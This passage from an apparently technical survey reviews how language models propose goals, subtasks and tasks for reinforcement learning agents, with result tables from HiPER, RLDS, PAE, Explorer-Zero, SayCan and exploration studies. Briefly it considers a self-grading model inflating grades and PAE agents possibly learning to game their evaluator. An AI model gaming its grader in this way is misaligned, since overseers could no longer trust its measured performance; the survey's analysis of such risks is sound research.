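| No reinforcement learning | 8.3% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 82.8% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| RLOO | 69.7% | 75.5% | 52.1% | 65.7% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 85.4% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 95.3% | 97.4% | 71.4% | 83.3% |

HiPER's lead over GiGPO was especially large on ALFWorld tasks that involve finding and placing two objects, where the larger model scored 95.5% with HiPER and 79.2% with GiGPO. In WebShop, HiPER's 4-point lead with the smaller model is well within the variation between runs. HiPER also learned faster. With the larger model, it passed 80% in ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO needed about 140.

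Part of the gain comes from having the model write down its subgoals. When Peng and colleagues gave PPO the same three-part format, the smaller model's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 68.2% to 81.3%. HiPER, which builds on PPO, added another 14 points by assigning credit separately, so each change accounts for about half of the improvement. The format did not help GRPO, and before any training it lowered the model's success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%. GiGPO with the format reached 91.1%, which reduces HiPER's lead to about 4 points.

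### Splitting the reward among subtasks

HiPER lets the model choose its subgoals. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed list of subtasks for each type of task. The list for science experiments includes breaking the experiment into steps, finding the right objects and reasoning correctly about the results. Many of these subtasks are skills rather than subgoals, since they don't describe an outcome the agent can reach.

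Their method, RLDS, works as follows:

1. The agent makes six attempts at a task. It reviews up to three of the worst, then retries each from the point where it judges that things went wrong.
2. The same model grades every attempt from 1 to 5 on each subtask and names the turn that decided the result.
3. RLDS splits the attempt's reward R in proportion to the grades. Subtask k gets rₖ = R(gₖ − 1) / Σⱼ(gⱼ − 1), where g is the grade.
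4. It compares each share with the group's average for that subtask. The difference is the credit, which RLDS weights by the subtask's importance and concentrates around the deciding turn.

Suppose two attempts at an experiment both score 0.4. In the first, the agent gathers the wrong materials but reasons well. In the second, it gathers the right materials but reasons badly.

| | Grades (gathering, reasoning) | Shares of the reward | Credit |
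|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 2, 4 | 0.1, 0.3 | −0.1, +0.1 |
| Second attempt | 4, 2 | 0.3, 0.1 | +0.1, −0.1 |

GRPO would give both attempts zero credit because their total rewards are equal. RLDS instead encourages the good part of each attempt and discourages the bad part. When the subtasks are equally important, the credits within each attempt add up to zero, so they have an effect only because RLDS applies them to different deciding turns.

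A model that grades itself may inflate its grades, but the shares always add up to the reward from the environment, so the model can't earn more by doing this. It can still assign credit to the wrong step. RLDS also can't split a reward of zero, so if every attempt and retry fails completely, the group still provides no credit.

Terzolo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. The gains are relative to GRPO's score.

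| Benchmark | Task | Turns allowed | Gain over GRPO | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Carry out experiments described in text | 30 | 26.7% ± 4.8% | −11% |
| FrozenLake | Cross a grid without falling into a hole | 10 | 11.7% ± 3.8% | +139% |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 5 | 1.9% ± 5.1% | +126% |
| DeepResearch | Research a question with four tools | 10 | 0.7% ± 1.7% | +64% |

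In absolute terms, the first two gains are 11.5 and 9.8 points. Unlike the FrozenLake agents in SAMA's tests, these agents could see the whole grid, though they had to learn what its symbols meant.

The pattern fits the researchers' prediction that splitting the reward helps most when an agent does well on some subtasks and badly on others within the same attempt. Such mixed attempts were common in ScienceWorld and rare in HotpotQA. The gains also include the benefit of the retries and of extra training on the successful ones, neither of which plain GRPO has. The error margins account for the choice of test examples but not for differences between training runs.

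People still wrote the decomposition. Terzolo and colleagues needed several tries to write each list, and they recommend listing stages that follow one another in time. When the list contained general abilities such as "reasoning" and "tool use", the model tended to select the same deciding turn for every ability, which defeats the purpose of the split.

### Proposer-Agent-Evaluator: practice on real websites

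Both methods need a supply of tasks. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to write tasks for an agent that browses the web. Given the name of a website or some screenshots of it, the proposer writes tasks a user might want done. The agent, a version of the open model LLaVA, gets up to 10 steps per task. An evaluator then gives a reward of 1 or 0 based on the last three screenshots and the agent's answer. The agent learns by imitating its successful attempts.

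In the main experiments, Claude 3 Sonnet was both proposer and evaluator. The agents had already learned from Claude's demonstrations on other websites. The table shows how much the practice improved their performance.

| Test | Agent | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 websites used for practice | 7B | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| 13 websites used for practice | 34B | 22.2% | 33.0% |
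| 85 websites not used for practice | 7B | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| 85 websites not used for practice | 34B | 16.1% | 21.4% |
| WebArena Easy, copies of three sites | 7B | 18.0% | 24.6% |

Claude 3 Sonnet also scored the test on the 13 websites, so the agents could in principle have learned to get higher scores from it without getting better at the tasks. But they improved about as much on WebArena Easy, where programs checked the results, and Claude disagreed with human judges on only 8.6% of attempts.

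The proposer and evaluator didn't have to be good at the tasks themselves. Qwen2-VL-7B completed only 1.4% of the tasks on the 13 websites, but the smaller agent still improved from 14.9% to 21.7% when Qwen2-VL-7B filled both roles. Thinking of a purchase and recognising the right product in a shopping cart are both easier than navigating the shop's website.

Other ways of judging success did worse. When Claude scored every step, its scores were too high, and the agent performed worse after practice than before. When Claude wrote programs to check success, they often required the agent to reach web addresses that Claude had made up, which made most of the tasks impossible.

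### Keeping proposals solvable

PAE relies on the proposer's knowledge of the website to keep tasks feasible. An impossible task wastes attempts, but the agent won't imitate any of them unless the evaluator wrongly marks one as a success. The larger difficulty is telling why the agent failed. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that the task may be invalid or the agent may not have learned it yet, so the task's validity needs a separate check.

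One solution is to have a language model write a program to check each task. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), the program first tests whether the task is possible on a copy of the site and later judges the agent's result. Such programs can be wrong too. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes one that rejected a permitted database query because the model had left the necessary tool off a list. In training, such an error would repeatedly penalise correct behaviour.

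Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, avoid written checks by making the proposer complete its own task first. The proposer and the solver, the agent that practises the tasks, begin as copies of the same model and take turns training:

1. The proposer explores the environment, announces a task and carries it out. It marks subtasks along the way, and the method saves the state of the environment after each one and at the end.
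2. A simple filter rejects tasks with redundant subtasks, or whose descriptions mention objects or apps the proposer never encountered.
3. The solver starts from the same state and sees only the task description. It earns 1 for reaching the saved final state. Otherwise, it earns the fraction of the saved subtask states that it reached.
4. The proposer earns 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the solver's success rate, plus small bonuses for subtasks and for varied actions.

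The proposer's main reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time, 0.2 when it succeeds 10% of the time, and 0 when it always or never succeeds. Another common choice, described in *CompassPlay* (2026), is a reward of 1 − p for any task the solver sometimes completes, where p is the solver's success rate. This gives 0.9 for a task with a 10% success rate, so it favours tasks the solver rarely completes.

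The subtask rewards also give the solver something to learn from when every attempt fails, as long as some attempts get further than others. By the end of training, 22% of attempts in one environment earned no reward, compared with 39% without subtasks. However, a solver that reaches every subtask state but misses the final state earns 1, the same reward as for a success.

The table compares success rates in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and AppWorld (a set of simulated apps that an agent operates through code). The results for the first two are from a model with 4 billion parameters, and those for AppWorld are from one with 30 billion.

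| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Tasks written by people | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then tasks written by people | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

R-Zero also trains its proposer, but treats the solver's most common result as correct. In Self-Challenging, a fixed model writes each task along with a program to check it. Explorer-Zero did better than both. In AppWorld, it came within 3 points of training on human-written tasks, which took AppWorld's creators five months to prepare. The agents in the last row trained for 200 more steps on their own tasks, so some of their lead may come from the extra training.

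Liu and colleagues also tested a proposer that wrote tasks without trying them. An agent trained on these tasks succeeded 4.8% of the time in ScienceWorld, less than it did without training. When the proposer carried out its tasks, the success rate rose to 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9%. A language model's general knowledge was evidently a poor guide to what this environment allowed, so the proposer had to explore it.

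### Agents that stop exploring

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models explore without a task. They placed agents in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a crafting game, and told them to learn as much as possible within 100 steps. For each environment, a program listed checkpoints from the simulator's internal state: places, objects and the actions that work on them. An agent's score was the percentage of checkpoints it discovered.

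| Model | Checkpoints covered | After training on tasks with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | not tested |

The small models explored little, and training on tasks made them explore less. In one bedroom, an agent trained only on tasks looked around once and then declared itself done. Some of the decline may therefore come from agents stopping when they have no task, rather than from a loss of ability. But this kind of agent showed the same habits during tasks. In failed attempts, 63.4% of its actions were repetitions, and it never recovered from an error.

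To fix this, Ye and colleagues mixed the two kinds of practice. For every five attempts at a task, the agent made one exploration attempt, and its reward was the share of checkpoints it covered. They then tested the agents with and without a chance to explore and write a summary before each task. The table shows average success rates across the three environments.

| Model and training | Task only | Exploration first |
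|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Mixed training helped even without the exploration phase, and repetitions in failed attempts fell to 24.9%. Exploring first helped only the agents that had practised it. For the others, a superficial summary gave no benefit at best. The exploration phase also requires extra interaction before every task, and the checkpoint reward requires access to the simulator's internal state.

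In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that training narrows an agent's behaviour mainly in unfamiliar environments. They compared how often a single attempt succeeds with how often at least one of eight attempts does. In ALFWorld and WebShop, both rates rose during training. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and in FrozenLake, the single-attempt rate rose slightly while the eight-attempt rate fell. In those two environments, the agent became more reliable at what it could already do but lost some of its other ways of succeeding.

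Both games present their grids as strings of symbols, which were much harder for the model to predict than ordinary descriptions. Chen and colleagues added text giving the coordinates of the important objects. Their full method, SPA, also fine-tunes the model on its own past episodes before reinforcement learning. In those episodes, SPA replaces the model's descriptions of the current state and predictions of the next one with the true states, so that the model learns how the game responds. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

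| Training | Sokoban, one attempt | Best of eight | FrozenLake, one attempt | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 47.3% | 17.2% | 49.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 34.0% | 22.1% | 30.7% |
| The same, with coordinates | 52.7% | 53.9% | 27.6% | 34.8% |
| SPA | 59.8% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 75.0% |

A language model can read any text an environment produces, but may still need something like a captioner to describe an unfamiliar state in words it can use. In Sokoban, most of the improvement in single attempts came from the coordinates alone. In FrozenLake, coordinates helped much less, and most of the gain came from learning how the game responds to each move.

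## How often the proposals are wrong

The share of wrong proposals is a poor guide to how well an agent will learn, as ELLM's two prompts showed. Some mistakes waste a little of an agent's practice, while others make a task almost impossible to learn, so it helps to sort them by their effect on training.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has to serve buttered toast, and a language model writes the subgoals.

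| Error | Example | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible subgoal | Soften the butter in the microwave, in a kitchen without one | The agent never earns the reward. If the subgoals form an ordered list, it never gets to the later ones either. |
| Unfit for the present situation | Take the toast out while the toaster is empty | There is no reward for now, but the subgoal is useful if the model proposes it again later. |
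| Wrong order | Butter the bread, then toast it | The agent gets stuck, or earns a reward for a step that spoils the next one. |
| Missing step | Nothing about switching the toaster on | The agent has to find the step by chance. |
| Sensible goal that does not help | Wash a cup | The agent earns the reward and keeps practising something irrelevant. |

Tests of language models contain many wrong proposals. In *HEAL* (2025), a study of household planners, a model asked to arrange some chairs set the goal of putting a chair in the state "arranged", which the simulator didn't have. *MindTopo* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, has a category for legal moves that don't advance the objective, such as turning an irrelevant pipe piece. It has another for moves that look reasonable but cause failure later, such as blocking one cell in a way that lets a cat escape through another. A subgoal of the second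 kind does more harm than a useless one, because the agent learns to make moves that lead to failure.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) puts illogical order and missing prerequisites in one category. This is reasonable for judging finished plans, but in training the two errors can slow the agent by very different amounts. In the earlier twelve-action example, leaving out one intermediate subgoal raised the number of tries from 768 to 65,792, while a useless subgoal as long as the others would add only 256. The omission therefore added as many tries as 254 useless subgoals would, provided none of them leads to a dead end.

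### Why a missing step is hard to notice

A missing subgoal is harder to notice than a wrong one, because nothing on the model's list points to it. Watching the agent doesn't help much either. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark for spotting mistakes in household tasks, counts a skipped subgoal as an omission only at the end of the task, because until then the person might still do it. An agent with sparse rewards may never reach the end of its task, and its failure looks the same whether the list lacks a subgoal or the agent needs more practice.

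Counting omissions also requires a list of what a good plan must contain. *PlanningBench* (2026) sets tasks with explicit constraints, so it can count the plans that ignore one. Wrong calculations or assignments were the main fault in 61% to 84% of the failed plans, depending on the model, and omitted constraints could have been the main fault in at most 29%. There is usually no such list in an open-ended environment, where researchers ask a language model for goals because nobody has written them down.

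When the learner is itself a language model, training can make an omission worse. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using a puzzle world where a key normally opens a chest four times in five. In some games the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million recorded games, which let them control how often a model saw a player switch to the hammer after the key failed. They then trained the models further with a version of GRPO.

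When the recorded games showed a switch from the key to the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. None of 90 runs learned to when the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions. Training kept rewarding the key because it usually works, and the small probability the models had given the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half.

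A group of attempts can teach the switch only if at least one of them uses the hammer and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability p, a group of N attempts contains a success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Half of the runs learned the switch when this probability, summed over all the groups in the run, reached about 35. With p = 0.001 and groups of 8, that would take about 4,400 groups, or 35,000 attempts. A rare step can therefore be learned with enough practice, and 15 of 20 runs did learn the 1-in-232 switch with four to eight times as many attempts. The threshold of 35 can't be applied to a large model, because it depends on the learning rate and the size of the model, and the largest model tested had only 85 million parameters.

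The models also generalised. Of the 72 runs that learned the switch for at least one kind of obstacle, 53 learned it for all nine, including some where the model had hardly ever tried it. An agent may therefore be able to recover a missing step if it has learned a similar one elsewhere.

### Six potions

OMNI and similar methods assume that a language model has learned people's sense of which goals are interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the goals that models and people choose for themselves.

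Each of the six potions in their game needs two or four ingredients in a fixed order that the player has to discover. On every turn, the player picks a potion, then the ingredients, and finds out whether the recipe was right. Some recipes contain clues to others. After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, the player chooses potions freely for 144 turns. In a surprise test, the player then has to make each potion four times, along with two new ones whose recipes follow from the others.

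The 175 people in the comparison came from an earlier study and got no extra pay for learning recipes. Each of the five models played a text version 50 times, with its full history in the prompt. One of them, Centaur, was fine-tuned on psychology experiments. The table shows averages.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 68% | 7% | 26% |
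| Correct on the test, same six potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Correct on the test, two new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 88% | 62% | 63% |
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | 53% | 93% | 94% | 93% | 35% |
| Variety of choices (potions) | 5.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The last row shows eᴴ, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the choices and pᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion i. This is the number of equally popular potions that would give the same entropy.

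GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player would get after learning a single recipe. Qwen3 did much the same with less success. Both models scored well above people while choosing their own goals, but far below them on the test.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the same potion without having found a recipe. The potion it chose most often was the first on the list in all 50 runs, and in the median run it never got a recipe right. Two-ingredient potions made up 62% of its choices on average, but it mostly chose them in some runs and mostly avoided them in the rest.

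Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It chose easy potions and repeated itself about as often as they did, and it learned all six recipes in nearly every run. But people's test scores varied much more than Gemini's. Every model differed more from the person most similar to it than people typically differed from each other. No model tried recipes as systematically as people, many of whom worked through the ingredients in the order shown on the screen.

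### Reasoning, personas and invented words

Molinaro and colleagues then varied the experiment to see whether the differences would disappear.

Step-by-step reasoning of up to 100 words raised success during free choice to 79% for Gemini, 99% for GPT-5 and 85% for Qwen3. On the test, success rose to only 32% for GPT-5 and 38% for Qwen3. Qwen3 repeated itself less, but GPT-5 chose the same potion 98% of the time. A hundred words is little by current standards, and GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting in the main experiment, so these results don't show what the models would choose after thinking for longer.

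Telling the models to act like the university students in the original study had little effect on GPT-5 and Qwen3, but Gemini overshot. It repeated its last potion only 33% of the time and cycled regularly through all six about ten times per game, compared with twice for people.

One further version replaced the potions and ingredients with acrobatic moves, and another replaced them with invented words such as "dax" and "blicket." GPT-5 still repeated its last choice 99% of the time in both. Claude's success rate rose to 45% with acrobatic moves but only to 17% with invented words. The narrow choices therefore don't come from anything the models associate with potions.

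The newest model in the study, GPT-5.4, played the original visual version in a browser. It got 27% of its recipes right during free choice and 18% on the test. It chose the same potion 84% of the time, often without having brewed it successfully. Misreading the screen may explain some of these results.

### Should a proposer choose like a person?

Molinaro and colleagues point out that matching people is not always desirable, and in their second experiment it would mean copying a mistake. Players fill fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time and lose their progress when they switch to another. People stick with their first choice even after a better offer has made switching worthwhile. On a scale where 0 is optimal and positive values mean too much persistence, people scored 3.2, Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 2.7 and GPT-5 4.6. Claude switched in only 10 of 40 games.

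When goals are meant to train an agent, what the agent can do afterwards matters more than whether the goals resemble those people choose. By that standard, Gemini's choices in the potion game were better than people's, at least for the six recipes available. GPT-5's choices would make a poor curriculum, because the agent would master one easy goal and then practise it for the remaining turns.

GPT-5 might not propose such goals for another agent. The prompt described the game and asked which potion the model would like to create, but didn't mention that it should learn as many as possible. If the aim is to produce potions, repeating a recipe that works is sensible. OMNI's request for new tasks and ELLM's removal of goals already achieved both discourage repeating an easy success. Molinaro and colleagues did not test a prompt that discourages repetition, so their results mainly show what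 a model does without that encouragement to try something new.

Asking several copies of the same model doesn't always give more varied goals. Claude favoured the first potion on the list in every run, but Gemini's choices varied between runs about as much as choices varied between people.

### An agent that sets its own tasks

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a model more freedom. They instructed their agent, based on Qwen3-4B, to be curious, and let it read, write and list files in its working directory. In each run it proposed a task, solved it by writing and running code, and could save notes for later runs.

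The agent solved its own tasks well, but most were standard programming exercises: a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter, and several programs to recognise square numbers. The researchers attribute this to the many such exercises in the model's training data. The tasks were feasible and sensible, but added little to what the model could already do.

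The agent also repeated tasks when it had failed to record doing them, or had recorded the result without the task. It produced the most varied tasks when it stored the task, the actions and the outcome together. It explored its files only when the instructions encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent complied in the next run, but it didn't save the request and soon went back to behaving as it had before.

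Nachkov and colleagues describe what they observed but give no counts, so there is no error rate to compare with other studies. They also used a small model. A stronger one might do better, since Ye and colleagues found in *Look Before You Leap* that small models explored far less of their environments than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

A language model may also identify the right goal but fail to reach it. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) tested this in three settings of increasing difficulty, without training the models further.

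The first was the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 often settled on a bad machine early when prompted to maximise reward by pulling the best one. They explored better when prompted to find out which was best. With the second prompt, GPT-4 did about as well as standard algorithms if one of two machines paid out at least 40 percentage points more often than the other, but it struggled when the difference was 20 points.

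In the second setting, a 5 × 5 grid, the models reached a reward at a known position in 95–100% of episodes. When the position was random and hidden, so that they had to search, the success rate depended on the model and the prompt.

| Model | Asked only for an action | Asked to plan first | Told to use its record of visited cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 68% | 27% | 50% |
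| GPT-4 | 70% | 84% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 68% | 86% | 86% |

The models often went back to cells they had already searched, although the prompt contained their full history. Planning helped the two stronger models and made Gemini 1.0 much worse.

A companion study, *Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva et al., 2025), tested how well the same models and two smaller ones could predict the result of each move on such a grid. Most errors occurred at the edges, where a model might wrongly predict that the agent could not move along the wall. The larger models made no such errors once the prompt stated the rules, so a proposer that misjudges what is possible may just need a better description of the rules.

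In the third setting, Atari, GPT-4o received four frames of a game and a list of the available actions, but no explanation of the rules. For comparison, the table shows scores for Rainbow, a reinforcement learning agent, after different amounts of training.

| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 2.5 million steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 199 | 3,351 |
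| Solaris | 600 | 681 | 1,137 | 12,326 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 50 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1,188 |
| Pitfall | −158 | −26 | −7 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 125 | 69,571 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o correctly identified the key as its goal, and in Pitfall it recognised that it had to jump over the pit, but it then failed because it mistimed its movements. Sasso and colleagues call this the knowing–doing gap. In Venture, the model lacked the knowledge as well, because it could not tell which shape on the screen was its own character.

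The gap is a reason to leave control to a separate learner, and the researchers tried a simple version of this. While a PPO agent learned Freeway, a vision-language model occasionally took over for a stretch of steps. Over 100,000 steps and five runs, this agent learned considerably faster than PPO alone or PPO with a novelty reward. The researchers present the result as an upper limit because they chose Freeway knowing that the model's strategy, to keep moving up across a road, was right and easy to carry out. A fixed rule that sometimes pressed "up" might have helped as much, but they didn't test one.

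All the models in these experiments are now old. A newer study, *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), found a related problem. It placed complete solutions to programming and app-control tasks in the agents' environments. The agents consistently came across the solutions but rarely used them.

### Long plans

Early language models were bad at long plans, but recent ones are much better when they know the rules. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Each came with a formal description of every action's conditions and effects. A program checked whether the complete plan worked, so one wrong step meant failure.

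The researchers also replaced every name with a random string to test whether the models relied on familiar words. This change does not affect a conventional planning program.

| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
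| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Several of the models' correct plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. If errors were independent across steps, a model would need to get 99.65% of steps right to have an even chance of completing a 200-step plan.

Gemini's results still varied between types of problem. It solved all 45 problems of one type but only 16 of 45 of another, where a standard planner solved 34. It recognised four of the eight types despite the random names, including one that worked like Sokoban. But it lost only 7 problems in total on the four types it didn't recognise, so memory of similar puzzles can't account for most of its success.

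*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used an easier benchmark, PlanBench, which includes a blocks puzzle with misleading names. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself, but with the paper's planning system it solved all the problems in three of the four groups. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

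A formal description removes most of the difficulty of proposing goals, because a model can check each step against the listed actions and their conditions. In ELLM, the model had only a caption of the scene and its commonsense prior, which didn't include the need for a wooden pickaxe. The planning results therefore suggest that current models would make fewer ordering errors and omissions in a documented environment, but they give little indication of how the models would do in an undocumented one.

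### When familiar rules are reversed

Reversing rules makes a model's prior knowledge wrong, rather than removing it as random names do. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game whose rules are blocks of text on the board that the player can rearrange. A wall normally stops the player, but in some levels the rules turn the wall into the player's character or make lava safe. The researchers tested 45 levels with familiar rules, 45 with rules that contradict common sense and 50 in which the rules change during play.

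| | Familiar | Contrary to common sense | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a tutorial | 96% | 82% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 13% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 13% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program | 71% | 31% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing a program | 69% | 31% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, writing a program | 40% | 31% | 36% |

The rules were visible, so the models didn't have to discover them. They did better when they wrote a program to solve the level instead of listing moves, but still failed most of the levels with unfamiliar rules. Some of the drop on those levels may be because the puzzles were harder, since people also did worse on them, though by much less.

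Xu and colleagues also report that larger models can rely more on their prior knowledge. When asked for the next move in words, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 favoured the commonsense answer over the rule-based one more strongly than the 8-billion-parameter version did. But when models from another family, Qwen2.5, played the game, the 72-billion-parameter version solved more of the contrary levels than the 7-billion-parameter one.

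The rules of a real environment may not be written down anywhere, and then prior knowledge can't replace experience, as SAMA's failure on the frozen lake showed. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), models run experiments to work out the laws of simulated worlds with altered physics. The strongest of 11 models passed about half the worlds and consistently failed when the explanation involved something hidden, such as an extra dimension.

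*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models on 20 text games with unfamiliar rules that players have to discover. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents play each game five or ten times and can learn from earlier attempts. Scores are on a common scale. Between 21 and 30 people played each game, and the human figures come from the person with the highest peak score in each.

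| | Best attempt | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 |

The top human score looks high because it is the best of more than 20, and the two strongest models had better averages. Current models can evidently learn rules that contradict their prior knowledge. But the benchmark has no matching games with familiar rules, so it doesn't measure how much that knowledge slowed them down.

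The agents varied their approach less than the best people did. After a disappointing attempt, the top three people in each game set a new personal record on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent based on Claude Opus 5 concluded after several failures that the more valuable gems could not be made, and kept repeating the recipes it knew. After one combination failed, another agent, which rewrote its own instructions between attempts, ruled out many combinations it had never tried, including one that would have worked.

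## Correcting proposals that do not fit the environment

Training alone removes some bad proposals, since an agent never earns a reward for an impossible goal. But the agent uses up experience on each of them, and its failures don't show which step is missing from a list. Researchers have therefore added checks that compare a language model's proposals with the environment. Connecting the model's output to what is present and possible in a particular environment is called grounding.

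### Weighing usefulness by the chance of success

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan, a system that lets a robot carry out everyday requests in an office kitchen. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model PaLM gives each description a probability of being the right next step. A second network looks at the camera image and estimates whether the skill would succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplies the two and runs the skill with the highest score:

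score = p(skill is useful | instruction) × p(skill succeeds | current state)

The success estimates come from reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the robot received a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 otherwise. With that reward and no discounting, a skill's expected return equals its probability of success.

Suppose a user says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the robot is in an empty part of the kitchen. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

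| Skill | Useful | Succeeds from here | Score | Useful, after finding the sponge | Succeeds from there | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.560 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model rates picking up the sponge as the most sensible step, but the robot does not select it because there is no sponge within reach. Once the robot has found one, picking it up outscores the other skills by a wide margin.

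Multiplication can also rank the wrong skill first. If the robot had only a 0.1 chance of successfully picking up a sponge, that skill would score 0.07, and the robot would drive to the table instead.

In a replica of the kitchen, SayCan planned 84% of 101 instructions correctly, compared with 67% without the success estimates. The gap was widest on 11 instructions, such as putting a can on the counter, that the robot received with part of the job already done. SayCan planned 7 of these (64%) correctly with the estimates and 2 (18%) without. The robot completed 74% of all the instructions in the replica and 60% in the real kitchen.

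The language model caused 65% of SayCan's errors, and wrong success estimates caused the rest. On long tasks, the model often stopped too early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects. It also had trouble with requests like "a snack that isn't an apple", where success estimates don't help because fetching an apple is feasible. SayCan also can't easily recover when a skill fails despite a high estimate.

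SayCan's robot had finished learning its skills before it was given instructions. An agent that is still learning would need a different way to estimate whether a goal is feasible, because its success rate is close to zero both for impossible goals and for goals it hasn't mastered yet. Multiplying the language model's scores by that rate would steer the agent away from the goals it most needs to practise.

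### Testing the model's guesses in the game

Experience can separate the two cases, at a cost. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, developed DECKARD, an agent that treats a language model's knowledge of Minecraft as a set of hypotheses. Before training, Codex writes down what a player needs for each of 391 items. These guesses form a graph in which each item is a subgoal with links from its ingredients and tools. Many of them were wrong:

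| What Codex had to guess | Correct, all items | Correct, 37 items in the tool tree |
|---|---|---|
| Whether players collect the item or craft it | 57% | 100% |
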